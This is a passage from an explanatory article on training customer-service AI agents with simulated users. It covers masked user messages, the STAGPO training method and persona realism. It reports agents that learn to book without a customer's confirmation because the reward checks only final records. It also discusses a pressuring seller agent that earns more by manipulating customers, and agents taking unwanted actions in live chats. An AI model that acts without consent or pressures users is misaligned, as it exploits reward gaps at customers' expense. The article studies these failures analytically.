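| Users in training | Shop, clear users | Shop, 40% masked | Booking, clear users | Booking, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
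| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Gradual rise from 0 to 40% | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Masking lowered every agent's success, and training with masked users didn't clearly help. With 40% masking, the best agent trained with masked users beat the one trained with clear users by 2 points on the shop tasks and 3 on the booking tasks, but three runs of a single configuration with the smaller model differed by up to 6 points. On the shop tasks, training at a fixed masking rate also lowered success with clear users by 7 to 9 points.

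The results for the 2-billion-parameter model are less stable, so the evidence from the larger model is firmer. On booking tasks with 40% masking in both training and testing, GRPO reached 62.1% in the first experiment and 72.0% in a later one, which averaged three runs and used validation tasks to choose when to stop.

When Bao and colleagues told the agents that replies might be incomplete, the agents asked questions five times as often after a masked message, but their success hardly changed. The researchers also continued conversations in several ways from 150 points where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. Restoring the lost words raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat the message recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check of the labels. Asking after every masked message recovered only 12%. The agents seemed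 unable to tell which gaps mattered. When asked to list the missing details, they also listed more than half of the details they already had.

Training with clear users also taught the agent the bad habit of acting without confirmation. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the untrained model asked again in 74% of cases, while the model trained with clear users went ahead without the answer in 78%. The reward checks only the final records, so if users always give a clear yes in training, the agent has no incentive to wait for one.

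### Crediting the turn that filled the gap

The remedy that Bao and colleagues propose, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), is the method mentioned earlier that credits single turns with the help of the agent's hidden notes on what the task needs and lacks. To find matching notes, the software reduces each one to a short key: the pending task, which details the agent knows, and how its last tool call turned out. Turns from different rollouts with the same key count as the same situation, even if one customer wants a table for two and another a table for six. Each of these turns then gets an additional advantage:

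step advantage = (0.95ⁿ · R − group average) / standard deviation of the task's rewards

R is the rollout's final reward and n is the number of turns left. In an example adapted from the paper, three rollouts reach a point where the agent has every detail of a restaurant booking except the day. Four of the task's eight rollouts succeed, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

| Next action | Final reward | Turns left | GRPO's advantage | Step advantage | Total |
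|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | 1 | 3 | +1 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day | 0 | 11 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

STAGPO adds a penalty for the turn where the agent booked without knowing the day, on top of the −1 that GRPO gives the whole failed conversation.

On booking tasks with 40% masking, the smaller model reached 76.8% with STAGPO, 74.0% with InfoPO and 72.0% with GRPO. For the larger model, the figures were 81.5%, 77.9% and 74.8%. However, the STAGPO agents first learned from 33 of the model's own successful conversations, and the GRPO agents did not. For the smaller model, adding this preparation lowered GRPO's score to 62.5%, while removing it lowered STAGPO's to 67.1%, below the 72.0% for GRPO. STAGPO's advantage therefore depends on combining the preparation with its training method. Writing the notes was also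 not enough without the grouping, and an agent trained that way scored 60.1%.

Much of the gain doesn't depend on training with masked users. STAGPO agents trained only with clear users scored 72.9% and 80.8% when tested with 40% masking. Training with masked users added about 4 points for the smaller model and less than 1 for the larger. The shop tasks give weaker support, because STAGPO also used a more detailed reward there.

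### Saying less and resisting more

A simulated customer that says less is not necessarily harder to manipulate, because it still has the same goals and would accept the same offers.

If masking hid 40% of acceptances from the pressuring seller, and the simulated customer never repeated them, the average reward would fall from 16 to 9.6 for fair offers and from 31.5 to 18.9 for pressure. Pressure would still earn almost twice as much. Masking might also favour a seller that repeats itself, since each repetition gives the customer another chance to say yes. A customer who answers every question in full but leaves after the second push is much harder to exploit, even though they say more.

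The Notre Dame result is strong evidence that added difficulty doesn't always improve training, but it doesn't test whether users who reject pressure would stop an agent from using it. There is reason to expect a different outcome with such users, because masking removes information the agent needs to earn its reward, whereas a customer who refuses to be pressured still rewards a good offer. The gains with impatient or rambling customers are also not evidence that an agent has become less manipulative. None of these studies compared how often agents lied or applied pressure before and after training with varied users.

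### Personas that resemble nobody

Developers often create variety by describing a persona in the simulator's instructions. Persona prompts slightly helped Suh and colleagues' writing assistant, but a language model told to be impatient or suspicious can easily exaggerate the trait. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten personas for each task and measured how closely the simulated users resembled people. In two of four settings, the simulator resembled people less with the personas than without them. On combined airline and shop tasks, the similarity score fell from 57.1 to 48.9, and the part of the score for reactions to errors fell from 54.4 to 32.9.

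They then used a search to find better personas. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas, and the software keeps versions whose simulated users pass for human and cover the range of human behaviour. It describes each conversation by 19 features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back, and calculates

error = average distance from each person to the nearest simulated user + average distance from each simulated user to the nearest person

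The first part grows when the personas leave out a kind of customer that exists, and the second when they include one that doesn't. The search raised the similarity score on the airline and shop tasks to 74.5, compared with 93.4 for people. It also found difficult users when it started from only polite, trusting and patient traits, which suggests that the difficulty came from the human data. Readers judged the users from the search to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real people, compared with 46.5% for the plain simulator's users.

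Chopra and colleagues also trained two agents by imitation, one on conversations with the plain simulator and one on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. With about 120 chats per agent, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 12 points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The agent trained on the mixture took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the other agent.

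The 19 features describe how users write and react but not which offers they accept, so a persona can sound like a real customer and still give in to pressure too easily. The share of each persona also matters, because a method that favours harder simulators can concentrate training on an unrealistic one. In the restaurant experiment, such a method gave one simulator 45.1% of the conversations.

A mixture of simulated users can also come close to people's average behaviour when none of its members is realistic. In the opening example, the population with 75% resistant users accepts pressure 22.5% of the time and fair offers 65% of the time, close to the 20% and 60% for people. But the other quarter accept pressure 90% of the time. An agent that learns to recognise them by how they write would then pressure real customers who write the same way, most of whom might leave.
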